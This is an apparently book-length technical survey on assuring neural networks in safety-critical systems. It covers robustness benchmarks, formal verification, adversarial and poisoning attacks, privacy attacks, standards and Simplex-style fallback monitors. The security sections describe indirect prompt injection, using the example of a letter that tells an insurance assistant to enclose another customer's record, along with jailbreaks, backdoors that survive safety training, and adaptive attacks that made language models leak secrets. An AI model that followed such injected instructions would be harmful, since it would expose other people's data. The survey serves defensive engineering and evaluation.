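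These benchmarks were built when developers trained networks on small, curated image collections. Current vision models learn from huge numbers of web images, many of them already blurred, noisy or compressed. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) argues that a high score on ImageNet-C may now show only that a model was trained on similarly damaged images.

The researchers therefore designed six artificial distortions that rarely occur on the web and applied them at five levels of intensity to pictures from 16 broad classes, such as dogs, boats and chairs. The table shows one model's accuracy before and after it trained on other pictures with the same distortions.

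| Distortion | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8% | 99.2% |
| Checkerboard of bright and dark squares | 88.2% | 97.8% |
| Shifted strips and colours, like a digital glitch | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Overlapping geometric shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Picture rebuilt from bent vertical lines | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Picture rebuilt from small tiles of other pictures | 45.2% | 80.6% |
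| Patches of other pictures stuck on top | 24.6% | 67.4% |

Accuracy on clean pictures was almost perfect both times, so it did not reveal these differences. Because the gains after training were large, a robustness score is also hard to interpret without knowing what the model was trained on. A developer who trains on the distortions in a standard test can pass it without making the product more robust to anything else.

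Li and colleagues also tested 19 people. On three of the distortions, the best models clearly beat the best person, and on the others the two were roughly level, although people beat every model on the most intense vertical lines. A few years earlier, people had been far better than models on unfamiliar images. The models tested date from 2024 or before. Newer ones may do better still, but developers may have trained them on the test images, which are now public.

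Models and people still made different mistakes. Agreement between their errors ranged from 0 to 0.4, on a scale where 0 means no more overlap than chance would produce and 1 means that they fail on exactly the same pictures. A model can therefore match people's average accuracy but fail where a human supervisor would not expect it to.

The evidence that LAION-C's distortions are unfamiliar to models is partly circular, because Li and colleagues treat low accuracy as one sign of unfamiliarity. They also compared the images' features with those of a large web collection, and found that LAION-C was further from the collection than ImageNet-C was. Because the distortions are deliberately unrealistic, a developer can't use the scores to judge how well a camera would work in sleet and would need to test it on pictures of sleet.

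### How an average hides a failing condition

The model in the table averages 57% accuracy over the six distortions, but its accuracy on individual distortions ranges from 25% to 88%. An average hides poor performance even more when the bad condition is also rare.

Suppose a test set has 10,000 pictures, of which 100 show sleet. The network gets 40 of the sleet pictures wrong and 99 of the other 9,900. Its overall error rate is 1.4%, and the held-out bound guarantees at most 2.6%. Both figures are correct, but the network fails on 40% of the sleet pictures. The sleet estimate is also imprecise, with a margin of 12 percentage points, because it is based on only 100 pictures.

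When a network is 95% accurate, Galibert and colleagues want developers to ask how the errors in the other 5% of cases are distributed. If the errors are spread thinly over all conditions, other parts of the system may be able to catch them. If they all occur in sleet, a self-driving car that uses the network may be unable to drive safely in sleet at all.

### Accuracy in every part of the operating domain

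The National Academies conclude that current learned components do not meet safety-critical standards because their training gives little weight to rare events. They want developers to redesign these components to maintain verified levels of accuracy throughout the operating domain, not just on average.

They also found that developers can't check some of the necessary assumptions before deployment. One is that the training data vary in every important way that future inputs will. A network learns only the features it needs for its training task. If it learned to tell cars from lorries by their shape, it may ignore the flashing lights on a new kind of vehicle, and a mechanism for detecting unfamiliar inputs may miss them too. Developers can hold back some unusual objects from training as a test, but only deployment can show whether the unfamiliar objects the system encounters resemble the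 ones they chose.

The committee nevertheless thinks developers can narrow the gap by engineering the data scenario by scenario. They start from a catalogue of scenarios, such as turning right across a pedestrian crossing in rain, and set stricter accuracy targets where an error would do more harm. They then train on increasing amounts of data, plot how accuracy improves, and estimate how much more data each scenario needs. During training, they can weight errors in dangerous scenarios more heavily. Testers check each scenario separately afterward.

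This protects against a changed mix of cases, because the overall error rate is a weighted average:

overall error rate = sum over all scenarios of (share of cases × error rate in that scenario)

If every scenario has an error rate of at most 1%, the overall error rate stays at or below 1% however common each scenario becomes, because it is an average of the scenario rates and can't exceed the largest of them.

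This protection requires many test cases. A team needs 10,000 per scenario to get a margin of 1.2 points in each of 50 scenarios, or 500,000 in total. To be 95% confident that all 50 results hold at once, it needs about 23,000 per scenario, or 1.15 million in total.

The other causes of shift are harder to remove this way. Simulated scenarios must still be compared with real recordings, and a network can learn a shortcut within a scenario. Average performance on "pedestrian crossing in rain" can hide a failure on people with umbrellas, just as the overall average hid the failure in sleet.

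A single network that must handle every possible mix may also become so conservative that it performs poorly. The National Academies suggest research on systems that adapt in real time or switch between several models. Engineers can test each model in advance if the system only switches between them, but not if a network changes its own weights in service.

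## Proofs of robustness to small input changes

Tests cover only a limited number of inputs, however carefully engineers choose them. For some requirements, engineers can instead prove that a network gives an acceptable answer for every input in a defined region. Most research on such proofs concerns regions that contain one picture and all its near-copies, because even very accurate networks can give wrong answers for near-copies.

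### Adversarial examples and local robustness

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model get it wrong. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) traces the problem to a well-known paper by Szegedy and colleagues, whose main example was a change to an image's pixels that people could not see.

A network *f* is locally robust at an input *x* if no such change exists within a chosen distance ε:

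f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ within distance ε of x

Researchers mostly measure the distance in one of two ways:

- The L∞ distance is the largest change to any single number in the input. Computers usually store colour values from 0 to 255, so a limit of 8/255 lets every value in the picture move up or down by as much as eight steps.
- The L2 distance is the square root of the sum of all the squared changes. It allows a large change in a few places or a small change everywhere.

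Each picture in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures, consists of 3,072 numbers. If each number runs from 0 to 1, an L2 limit of 0.5 allows one number to change by half its range, or all of them to change by about 2.3/255 each.

Testers can't try every near-copy of a picture. With an L∞ limit of 8/255, each of the 3,072 numbers in a small picture can take up to 17 values, so the picture can have up to 17³⁰⁷² near-copies, a number with nearly 3,800 digits. Testers have to search for a near-copy that fools the network or prove that there is none.

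### What attacks can show

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, uses the first approach. It runs a standard set of attack programs called AutoAttack and records how many test pictures a network still classifies correctly. These are three of its entries for CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

| Network | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current leader, from 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% | None listed |
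| Network with ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% | None listed |
| Network designed for proofs, from 2020 | 44.73% | 32.64% | 32.24% |

The leading network got its score through adversarial training, in which developers alter pictures to fool the network during training and teach it the right answers. Its developers also used 300 million synthetic images.

A failed attack doesn't show that every attack would fail. The network in second place scored 75.28% against AutoAttack, but a stronger attack reduced its score to 73.10% and another network's from 18.50% to 7.40%. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper limit on a network's true robustness, and proved accuracy is a lower limit. For the 2020 network the two are only 0.4 points apart, so we know its robustness almost exactly. However, it gets more than half of the unaltered pictures wrong.

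Robust networks also tend to make more mistakes on ordinary pictures. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 98 robust CIFAR-10 networks with ordinary ones. On average, the robust networks were 12.0 percentage points less accurate than the best ordinary network, and 7.6 points less accurate than ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. For a product that nobody is likely to attack, those extra errors could do more harm than the robustness prevents.

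### Interval bound propagation

Programs that look for proofs are called verifiers. One of the simplest methods they use is interval bound propagation, which passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers:

1. The verifier gives each input a range. A pixel with brightness 100 and a limit of eight steps gets the range 92 to 108.
2. At each multiplication or addition, it works out the lowest and highest possible results. If *a* and *b* both lie between 0 and 1, then 2*a* − 3*b* lies between −3 and 2.
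3. It applies the same reasoning to ReLU, the operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. The range −3 to 2 becomes 0 to 2.
4. At the end, it compares the ranges of the scores. If "pedestrian" scores at least 2.1 and "no pedestrian" at most 1.8, no picture in the region can change the answer.

The ranges always contain the true values, but they can be much too wide. Take

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), with x between 0 and 1

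The true output is always 0, because the formula subtracts a number from itself. But the verifier gives each ReLU(*x*) the range 0 to 1 and treats the two as unrelated, so it can only conclude that *y* lies between 0 − 1 = −1 and 1 − 0 = 1. If the requirement is that *y* never exceeds 0.5, the network meets it, but the verifier can't prove it. In a deep network, this kind of overestimate builds up from layer to layer.

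Splitting the region in two lets the verifier prove the requirement, because it gets bounds of −0.5 and 0.5 on each half, *x* from 0 to 0.5 and *x* from 0.5 to 1. Halving each input's range produces 32 pieces for a network with five inputs, but 2³⁰⁷² for a CIFAR-10 picture. For large networks, verifiers therefore often split on whether a particular ReLU receives a positive or a negative number, instead of splitting the input region.

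The leading verifiers combine splitting with linear bounds, which track how each value depends on the inputs. In the example, *x* is never negative, so ReLU(*x*) is *x*, and the verifier finds that *y* = *x* − *x* = 0.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing doesn't analyse the inside of the network at all. The developer makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each, runs the network on all of them and takes the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that this majority answer can't change within an L2 distance of

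R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the noise level and *p* is the probability that the network gives the top answer for a noisy copy. Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution, converts that probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5, the certified radius *R* is:

| Probability of the top answer | Certified radius |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.13 |
| 90% | 0.64 |
| 99% | 1.16 |

The proof works because changing the picture shifts the whole distribution of noisy copies. After a small shift, the new distribution still mostly overlaps the old one, so an answer given for 90% of the copies keeps its majority for any shift smaller than 0.64.

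A radius of 0.64 covers a change of about 2.9 brightness steps, on a scale of 0 to 255, to every number in a CIFAR-10 picture. In a photograph with 150,528 numbers, it covers a change of less than half a step to every number.

Developers have to estimate *p* from a sample. If all 10,000 noisy copies get the same answer, the zero-failure rule shows with 99.9% confidence that *p* is at least 99.93%, which gives a radius of 1.60. Using 100,000 copies would raise the radius only to 1.91. If the lower estimate of *p* is below one half, the method certifies no radius, as *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) explains.

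*LipNeXt* (2026), which presents a rival method without random sampling, criticises smoothing because up to about one certificate in 1,000 may be false and because each picture takes thousands or tens of thousands of runs of the network. For a car, the amount of computation is probably the more serious problem. At 10,000 runs per picture, a camera that takes ten pictures a second would require 100,000 runs a second. One false certificate in 1,000 matters less as long as the network gets far more than one picture in 1,000 wrong anyway.

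The guarantee also applies only to the majority answer, not to the network's answer for a single picture. The majority is large only if the network handles noise well, so developers often use a second model to remove noise from the copies first, as *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) describes.

### The ACAS Xu proofs

The best-known proofs about neural networks concern ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The version researchers studied uses 45 small networks with 300 neurons each. Each network takes five numbers that describe the positions and movements of two aircraft and scores five possible advisories. The system issues the one with the lowest score.

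In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues published ten requirements for these networks, along with a verifier to check them. One requirement is that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. This requirement covers a range of distances and speeds, not just near-copies of one recorded encounter. Researchers now check four requirements on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, for a total of 186 problems. The original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

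In the 2026 edition of VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers, three programs solved all 186 problems within the limit of 116 seconds per problem. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the networks met the requirement in 139 cases and broke it in 47. For each violation, the verifiers produced a specific encounter in which it occurs, which engineers can examine. The proofs are now routine enough that MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* (2026) presents them as a worked example for users of the company's commercial engineering software.

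### How far verifiers have come

α,β-CROWN, developed by a team led from the University of Illinois, won in 2026. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool.

The table shows the winner's results on networks of very different sizes.

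| Task | Weights in the network | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small pictures, vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Small pictures in 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Photographs (VGG16) | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

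The number of weights in a network is a poor guide to how hard its robustness is to prove. VGG16 is by far the largest network, but some of its 18 problems are easier because they allow a change to only one pixel. The vision transformers are much smaller, but their calculations are harder to bound. Two of the three traffic-sign networks classify more than 95% of German test signs correctly, yet α,β-CROWN found a slightly changed image that was misclassified in 36 of 45 problems and could not prove robustness in any.

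The percentages also don't show how often a proof would succeed in practice, because the people who propose the problems often remove the easy ones. For the vision transformers, they also removed most of the pictures whose classification an attack could change. A verifier called Act reported proofs for all 200 remaining pictures, but a program that always answered "robust" would have scored the same. Act received ten penalties for incorrect results on other problems.

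Even good verifiers make mistakes. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, received 94 penalties for wrong answers or missing counterexamples, and α,β-CROWN received one. An engineer who relies on a proof therefore has to justify trusting the verifier, as they would any other tool whose output nobody checks. Ladner and colleagues hope that verifiers will eventually have to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

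Rounding can also undermine a proof, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic but the computer in a vehicle rounds its results. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) provides 912 code samples with known correct verdicts, which developers can use to test tools that check the program as it will run.

### A proof about a weaker network

Developers can make proofs easier by training a network so that its bounds stay tight. One set of competition problems used six networks trained this way. The table gives α,β-CROWN's results for two of them on 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per picture.

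| Limit on the change | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Proved correct and robust | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |

Even a perfect verifier could raise the proved share to only 36.83% at 8/255, so the low figure is mostly due to the network's own weakness rather than missed proofs. A better verifier could help more at 2/255, where one picture in seven is still unsolved.

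The top network on RobustBench is correct on 73.71% of pictures under attack with the same 8/255 limit, about twice the proved share. A developer has to choose between a network that does much better against known attacks and one with a guarantee against all attacks of this size. If the main concern is errors on ordinary roads, the guarantee is hard to justify, because the network with the guarantee gets 43% of unaltered pictures wrong.

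### What a proof about pixels leaves out

Small pixel changes are a narrow part of the variation in what a camera records on a road. If fog lightens a dark coat from brightness 30 to 90, those pixels change by 60 steps, far beyond a limit of eight. A pedestrian who bends down to tie a shoe changes many pixels by even more. The proof covers neither picture, and an attacker who can put a sticker on a road sign isn't restricted to the changes it covers either.

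The proof also applies only to the pictures that someone chose to check and to near-copies of them, and the next picture from the camera will be neither. The share of test pictures with a proof is therefore still a test score, and like any other it can mislead when conditions change.

A wrong specification is harder to notice because the proof succeeds. Local robustness requires only that the answer stay the same, so a network that always answers "no pedestrian" is robust. Counting only correctly classified pictures rules this out if the labels are right. But if the labeller missed a pedestrian, the proof guarantees that the network will also answer "no pedestrian". Even with correct labels, someone in dark clothes at night may differ from the background by fewer than eight brightness steps. The region then includes pictures in which the person is no longer visible, and the answer should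 change for those pictures.

A failed proof can also mislead. Verifiers search for the worst change in the region, but random camera noise almost never produces it. A network can have a counterexample near every test picture and still make few errors in service, so engineers who need a failure rate have to get it from tests.

### Regions that match the real conditions

The objection is much weaker for small control networks. The five inputs of an ACAS Xu network are physical quantities, so engineers can define a region that contains every encounter they care about. Another set of competition problems, cersyve, requires a safety property to hold for every state a controlled machine can be in, within fixed limits. The machines have two to six state variables. The best verifiers solved all 12 problems, proving the property in six and finding counterexamples in the other six.

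These proofs still depend on correct sensor readings and an accurate description of the machine. In one set of problems about the stability of a small drone, α,β-CROWN proved 68 cases and found counterexamples to 12. But the problems model the drone's physics with a small neural network, so the proofs apply to a real drone only as far as that model is accurate.

For cameras, researchers can define a region by what causes the image to change, called a semantic perturbation, instead of by how much the pixels change. The MetaRoom problems concern an indoor robot whose camera moves or turns slightly. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of 100 cases and found six counterexamples, but the movements are tiny, such as a hundredth of a millimetre, which a robot travelling at one metre per second covers in a hundred-thousandth of a second. The problems also let each pixel vary separately within its own range, so some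 of the counterexamples may be pictures that no camera position would produce.

Verifiers can cover larger changes if a second network draws the pictures. Engineers connect it to the network under test, and the verifier varies the few numbers that control the drawing. In one set of problems, the second network slants handwritten digits, and the best verifiers proved 64 of 72 cases and found counterexamples to the other eight. In another, it draws a vehicle at a given distance ahead. α,β-CROWN proved that the estimated distance stayed close to the true one in eight of 21 cases and found counterexamples in 12.

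Engineers could treat fog the same way, with its density as one of the inputs. The proof would then cover every density in the chosen range, but only for fog as the second network generates it. They would have to compare the generated images with real fog, just as they have to compare a simulator with real roads.

The same approach also applies to text. In a set of 1,080 problems called safeNLP, each region is built from different wordings of a sentence, such as a question about whether a chatbot is human. A language model turns each wording into 30 numbers, and a network with about 4,000 weights classifies them. The best verifiers proved 418 cases and found counterexamples in the other 662, although some counterexamples may not correspond to any real sentence. The proofs cover the small classifier but not the language model that supplies its inputs.

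### What the standards ask for

ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), usually known as ISO/IEC TR 24029-1, surveys ways to assess the robustness of neural networks and groups them into statistical methods, formal methods such as proofs, and empirical methods such as field trials. Developers first state their robustness goals and choose the metrics and decision criteria. They then plan and run the tests, analyse the results and decide whether they have met the goals.

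The document's usable content is its procedure, because it contains no binding requirements and defines robustness as maintaining performance "under any circumstances", which no proof or test could establish. Like NIST's framework, it leaves the thresholds to its users, including the minimum ε and the minimum share of inputs with a proof.

Part 2 of the standard, published in 2023, explains how to choose and apply formal methods. According to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, a draft specification on checking AI systems, Part 2 recommends them for certain safety-critical systems, as do IEC 61508, ISO 26262 and the railway software standard EN 50128. A proof is therefore already a recognised form of evidence, if engineers can state the requirement mathematically.

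Aviation companies are trying this on fairly small networks. Collins Aerospace, which published a study of formal methods with EASA in 2023, gave the competition three networks that estimate how much longer an aircraft component will last. Some of its requirements concern small changes in the sensor readings. Others require the estimate to stay within a set range when the readings are within given limits, or to move in a consistent direction as the readings shift. Seven verifiers solved all 62 problems, proving that the networks met the requirement in 45 and finding inputs that violated it in the other 17.

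## Security requirements and attackers who adapt

Proofs that a system tolerates small changes to an image don't cover an attacker who puts a sticker on an object or has access to the training data, so developers also need evidence about what people could deliberately make the system do. A failure rate doesn't provide that evidence, because attackers don't choose their inputs at random.

How often a network fails by accident doesn't show how often it will fail under attack. Suppose a network misreads one traffic sign in a million, which may be good enough for ordinary driving. An attacker with a copy of the network can test 1,000 pictures a second, so at that error rate even trying pictures at random would turn up a failure in about 17 minutes on average. A search guided by the network's outputs would usually be much faster. The attacker can then put the failing sign in front of every passing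 car.

Attackers can also keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability *q*, independently of the others, then

probability of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

A defence that stops 99% of attempts has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 100 attempts, and a 95% chance in 300. An attacker who learns from each failure needs fewer attempts. The defence's success rate therefore means little unless the number of attempts is also stated.

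### Writing a security requirement

Security engineers call their description of the attacker a threat model. Take an assistant, built on a language model, that reads letters sent to an insurance company and replies to them. It can look up customer records. With illustrative numbers, its developers might settle on this:

| Item | Choice for the assistant |
|---|---|
| Asset | Customer records |
| Attacker's goal | Obtain another customer's record |
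| Knowledge | The assistant's design and defences, but no passwords |
| Access | Can send letters and read the replies |
| Budget | 1,000 letters over 30 days |
| Acceptable success rate | At most one such campaign in 100 |
| Detection and repair | Detect a leak within an hour and close the route within a day |

If the developers left out the budget, a supplier could pass by trying ten letters. They assume that the attacker knows the design because designs leak, and a defence that works only while it is secret can fail overnight. The finished requirement might read:

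> In each attack campaign, an outsider who knows the assistant's design sends it up to 1,000 letters over 30 days. No more than one campaign in 100 shall result in the outsider obtaining another customer's record, shown with 95% confidence. The operator shall detect a leak within one hour and close the route within 24 hours, if necessary by cutting off the assistant's access to customer records.

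Under the zero-failure rule, the testers need 299 campaigns without a leak, or almost 300,000 letters. Software can send that many, but nobody can draw a random sample of future attackers, so a pass shows only that the assistant withstood these testers at this budget. The time limits restrict how much an attacker can take if an attack succeeds anyway.

### Evasion

NIST's taxonomy *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) classifies attacks on learned components by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge, and by whether the attack happens during training or in use.

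Evasion attacks, which include adversarial examples, target a model that has already been trained. Researchers have fooled a road-sign classifier with black and white stickers, and face recognition with printed spectacle frames. These physical attacks are harder than editing an image file, because a sticker has to work from different distances and angles and in changing light.

Real attackers have often used cruder methods than tiny pixel changes. Researchers examined 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples, mostly made by simple means such as cropping, masking or blurring images. In the second half of 2020, the identity service ID.me recorded more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks, some with masks or pictures of other people. A requirement that covered only tiny pixel changes would have missed nearly all of these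 attacks.

Some conventional controls still help. Authentication can stop an intruder from altering pictures between the camera and the computer, though anyone can still put a sticker on a street sign. Ordinary programs also validate their inputs, for example by rejecting a date whose month is 13. No such rule separates a sign altered by an attacker from a dirty one, and according to Vassilev and colleagues, detecting adversarial examples is as hard as classifying them correctly.

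Limiting the number of queries slows attackers only a little. Attackers who see only a model's answers typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, and an attack developed on a substitute model often works on the real one.

### Poisoning

In a poisoning attack, someone tampers with a model's training. If this makes the model worse overall, developers usually notice the fall in accuracy. A backdoor is harder to find, because the model behaves normally until it encounters a trigger, such as a particular pair of sunglasses. An ordinary test set doesn't contain the trigger, so the model passes.

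The documented cases mostly involve systems that kept learning from the public. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay in 2016 after less than a day of conversations with Twitter users. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to Gmail to mislead its spam filter. Freezing a network before it enters service prevents this kind of attack.

Developers who train on web data face a different route of attack. Many large data sets are lists of web addresses, and an attacker can buy some of the domains and replace their contents. A conventional control works well against this. The publisher releases a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of each file, and anyone who downloads the data discards files that don't match their hashes. The check doesn't help if a file was already malicious when the publisher computed its hash.

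AI models have no equivalent of code review, because nobody can find a backdoor by reading the weights. Some backdoors survive further training, including safety training, by the company that bought the model. Tools that search for a backdoor's trigger generally rely on it being a fixed pattern, which newer attacks avoid.

### Privacy attacks

Attackers can also use a model to learn about its training data or the model itself. In membership inference, they work out whether a particular person's record was in the training data, which reveals a diagnosis if the data came from patients with one rare disease. In model extraction, they query the model to learn about it, which can give them a copy to use in preparing an evasion attack.

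Encryption and access control protect the database and the file of weights, but they don't stop a model from revealing training data in its answers to authorised users. Data is also harder to delete from a model. A company can delete a customer's row from a database in a moment, but to be sure of removing the row's effect on a model, it has to retrain the model from a point before training used that row.

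Privacy has a provable numerical limit, which most of this field lacks. Differential privacy adds random noise during training. In its simplest form, it guarantees that including or leaving out one record changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε. With ε = 0.1, that is a change of about 11%. The US Census Bureau used ε = 19.61 for its 2020 release, which allows a factor of about 330 million. The real leakage may be far smaller, but the guarantee doesn't show that. Vassilev and colleagues therefore recommend also measuring leakage, for example by planting recognisable fake records in the data and checking whether they can be found in the model's output.

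### Misuse and prompt injection

For models that generate text or images, the taxonomy adds misuse, in which users get around a developer's restrictions. An attempt to do this is usually called a jailbreak. Developers can log activity and ban accounts, as with any online service, but they can't list every wording that a model should refuse.

In indirect prompt injection, a third-party attacker hides instructions in something the model will read. A letter to the insurance company could contain a sentence telling the assistant to enclose another customer's file. The attack works because a language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text. Databases had a similar flaw for decades, which programmers learned to avoid by sending commands and data separately. Language models have no equally dependable way to separate the two. Developers can mark untrusted text or train a model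 to give it less authority, but neither gives full protection.

Least privilege, which means giving a component only the permissions it needs, is the conventional control that carries over best. If ordinary code lets the assistant open only the sender's own record, the hidden sentence can't expose anyone else's, however the model responds to it. Engineers can review and test that code in the usual way.

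### Repairing a learned weakness

When someone reports a security flaw in ordinary software, a programmer can usually find the faulty code and correct it. There is no such line of code behind a neural network's misreading of a sign with stickers on it. The developers can add such signs to the training data, but the retrained network may still fail on the next sticker design. It may also do worse on signs without stickers, so they have to verify it again.

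Cryptographers can prove some of their methods secure under stated conditions. Vassilev and colleagues point out that no comparable proofs exist for widely used learning algorithms, so developers adopt most defences because they seem to work. Operators therefore often have to meet a time limit for repair by containing the flaw instead. They withdraw a permission, or stop the sign reader from controlling the car's speed, while the developers look for a better fix.

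### Defences that pass fixed tests

Developers often test a defence against a fixed list of known attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin, 2025) examined 12 defences for language models and found that none was robust against strong attackers who adapted to the defence. In one comparison, human testers succeeded in every scenario and the fixed attacks in none. Defences for image classifiers have a similar history, and in one study researchers defeated 13 published defences.

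*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes more than 20,000 adaptive attacks on nine set-ups. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A check in ordinary application code on each outgoing response was the only defence that did not fail, with no leaks in 15,000 attacks. By the zero-failure rule, that would put the leak rate below one in 5,000, but only if future attacks resembled these. Such a check also needs something definite to look for, and a password is easier to specify than a confidential opinion.

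A defence that eventually fails still meets its requirement if breaking it takes more resources than the expected attacker has. In the same tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 leaked all their secrets within ten rounds, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 took longer.

A test protocol that could support the insurance company's requirement would need the following:

- The testers know how the defence works and develop new attacks for it. They get at least the budget in the requirement, and they report how success grows with the number of attempts.
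- People other than the developers take part, since developers have little reason to look hard for failures in their own product.
- The tests cover the complete system and count harm. If the model drafts a leak and the outgoing check blocks it, nothing has leaked.
- The protocol has a rule for alarms. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) counts an attack on a defence with alarms only if it succeeds before the first alarm. This is fair if someone acts on the alarm in time, so the protocol also needs a response time and a limit on false alarms.
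- The testers measure ordinary performance on the same version. An assistant that refuses every letter leaks nothing.
- The report lists the attacks that the testers left out. The web-agent benchmark, for example, excludes pixel-level changes and compromised browsers.
- The result expires when the product changes or a relevant new attack appears.

### How carmakers rate attacks

Engineers can use wear records to calculate the probability that a brake valve will fail, but they can't calculate the probability of an attack that way. Under ISO/SAE 21434, the cybersecurity standard for road vehicles, they instead rate how feasible an attack is. As Zhao notes, the standard covers a vehicle from concept to decommissioning.

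Engineers first list the vehicle's assets and the damage that compromising them would cause. They then trace the paths an attacker could take and rate the feasibility of each as high, medium, low or very low. One of the accepted methods considers five factors: the time an attack takes, the expertise, product knowledge and equipment it requires, and the attacker's opportunity to reach the target. The more an attacker needs, the lower the rating. Engineers combine the rating with the severity of the damage to decide which risks to treat.

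The method works better for a break-in to a control unit than for a sticker on a road sign. The first person to design a working sticker may need months and expert knowledge, but someone who copies it needs only a printer and a few minutes by the road. Feasibility is therefore much lower when rated for the inventor than for the copier, and once the design is public, only the copier's rating is useful. Keeping the network secret should also lower the rating less than it might seem, because attacks designed against one model often work on others.

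### What ETSI's baseline standard requires

The European standards body ETSI adopted a security standard for AI in December 2025, and national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it in turn. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) has 13 principles, from staff training to the disposal of old models. As in other standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation, and the difference matters:

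| Required | Only recommended |
|---|---|
| Security testing before release | Independent security testers |
| A record of where public training data came from | The address and date of each source |
| Logs of system and user actions | Analysis of the logs for anomalies and breaches |
| Security updates "where possible", with contingency plans | New security tests after a major update |

A company could therefore conform by testing its own product once and never reading its logs. Other requirements are firmer. Developers have to publish hashes for the model components they share, and an AI system may have only the permissions it needs on other systems. Developers also have to tell operators about threats they can't resolve, and operators have to tell users.

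The standard also requires AI systems to "withstand adversarial AI attacks", but it specifies no attacker, budget or success rate, so an assessor can't fail a product on this requirement, though they can check whether the logs exist. A baseline for every kind of AI could hardly set one success rate for all of them, so each developer has to supply the threat model. Another draft, prEN 18282, covers cybersecurity under the EU AI Act.

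### Combining safety and security analysis

Safety engineers collect failure rates and lists of hazards, while security engineers collect evidence that they have blocked attack paths and dealt with vulnerabilities. Zhao describes a framework by Johnson and Kelly that keeps the two kinds of work fairly separate, because the teams use different processes and language, but sets points at which the teams exchange information. In another approach, security-informed safety, engineers examine the safety case for claims that an attacker could defeat. Under guidance from Britain's National Protective Security Authority, a safety case that ignores security is incomplete.

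Sharing information between the safety and security teams can change the estimated risk. Suppose a car takes the speed limit from both its sign reader and a stored map, and speeds only if both are wrong. If each is wrong one time in 1,000, independently, both are wrong one time in a million. An attacker who alters both the sign and the map makes them wrong together, so multiplying the two error rates no longer gives the right probability. The safety team would not find this in its failure records, and the security team might not know that the safety argument depends on the two errors being independent.

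The teams' requirements can also conflict. A safety engineer may want the car to slow down whenever it can't read a sign, but then anyone could hold up traffic by painting over signs. Zhao cites a review that found research has concentrated on how security affects safety and still lacks explicit models of how each affects the other.

Repairs cause a similar conflict. After someone publishes a sticker that makes the network misread signs, the security team will want a retrained network in the cars within days, but the safety team may need months to show that the new network still recognises ordinary signs. If the car is safe without the sign reader, the maker can switch the reader off in the meantime.

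## Monitors, fallbacks and redundancy around a learned component

A carmaker can switch off a faulty sign reader only if the rest of the car is safe without it. Engineers can design for this from the start by assuming that the sign reader's neural network will sometimes be wrong and building a system that stays safe when it is, so most of what they have to prove concerns the simpler parts around the network.

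*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates the idea with an example about sorting. One program sorts lists very fast, but nobody can verify it. Another is slow but proven correct. The fast program may rearrange the items in a list but not add, remove or change any. A short check then tests whether the result is in order. If the check fails or the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list.

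The output is always correct, even if the fast program has many faults, because checking that a list is in order is much easier than sorting it. Many difficulties with learned components arise because their outputs can't be checked so easily.

### The Simplex arrangement

Engineers call Sha's version for machines the Simplex architecture. An unverified high-performance controller, such as a neural network, normally runs the machine, while a simple, verified controller stands by as a fallback. A switch hands control to the fallback before the machine leaves its safe envelope, the set of states from which the fallback can still keep it safe. The switch only has to check whether the fallback could still recover after a command, not whether the command is good.

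Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, which has no learned controller. Its normal flight control software is complex, but its secondary controller uses rules that Boeing developed for the 747, which had been in use for over 25 years. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay within the limits that the secondary one can handle. The fallback may fly less efficiently because, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out, it only has to maintain or restore safety.

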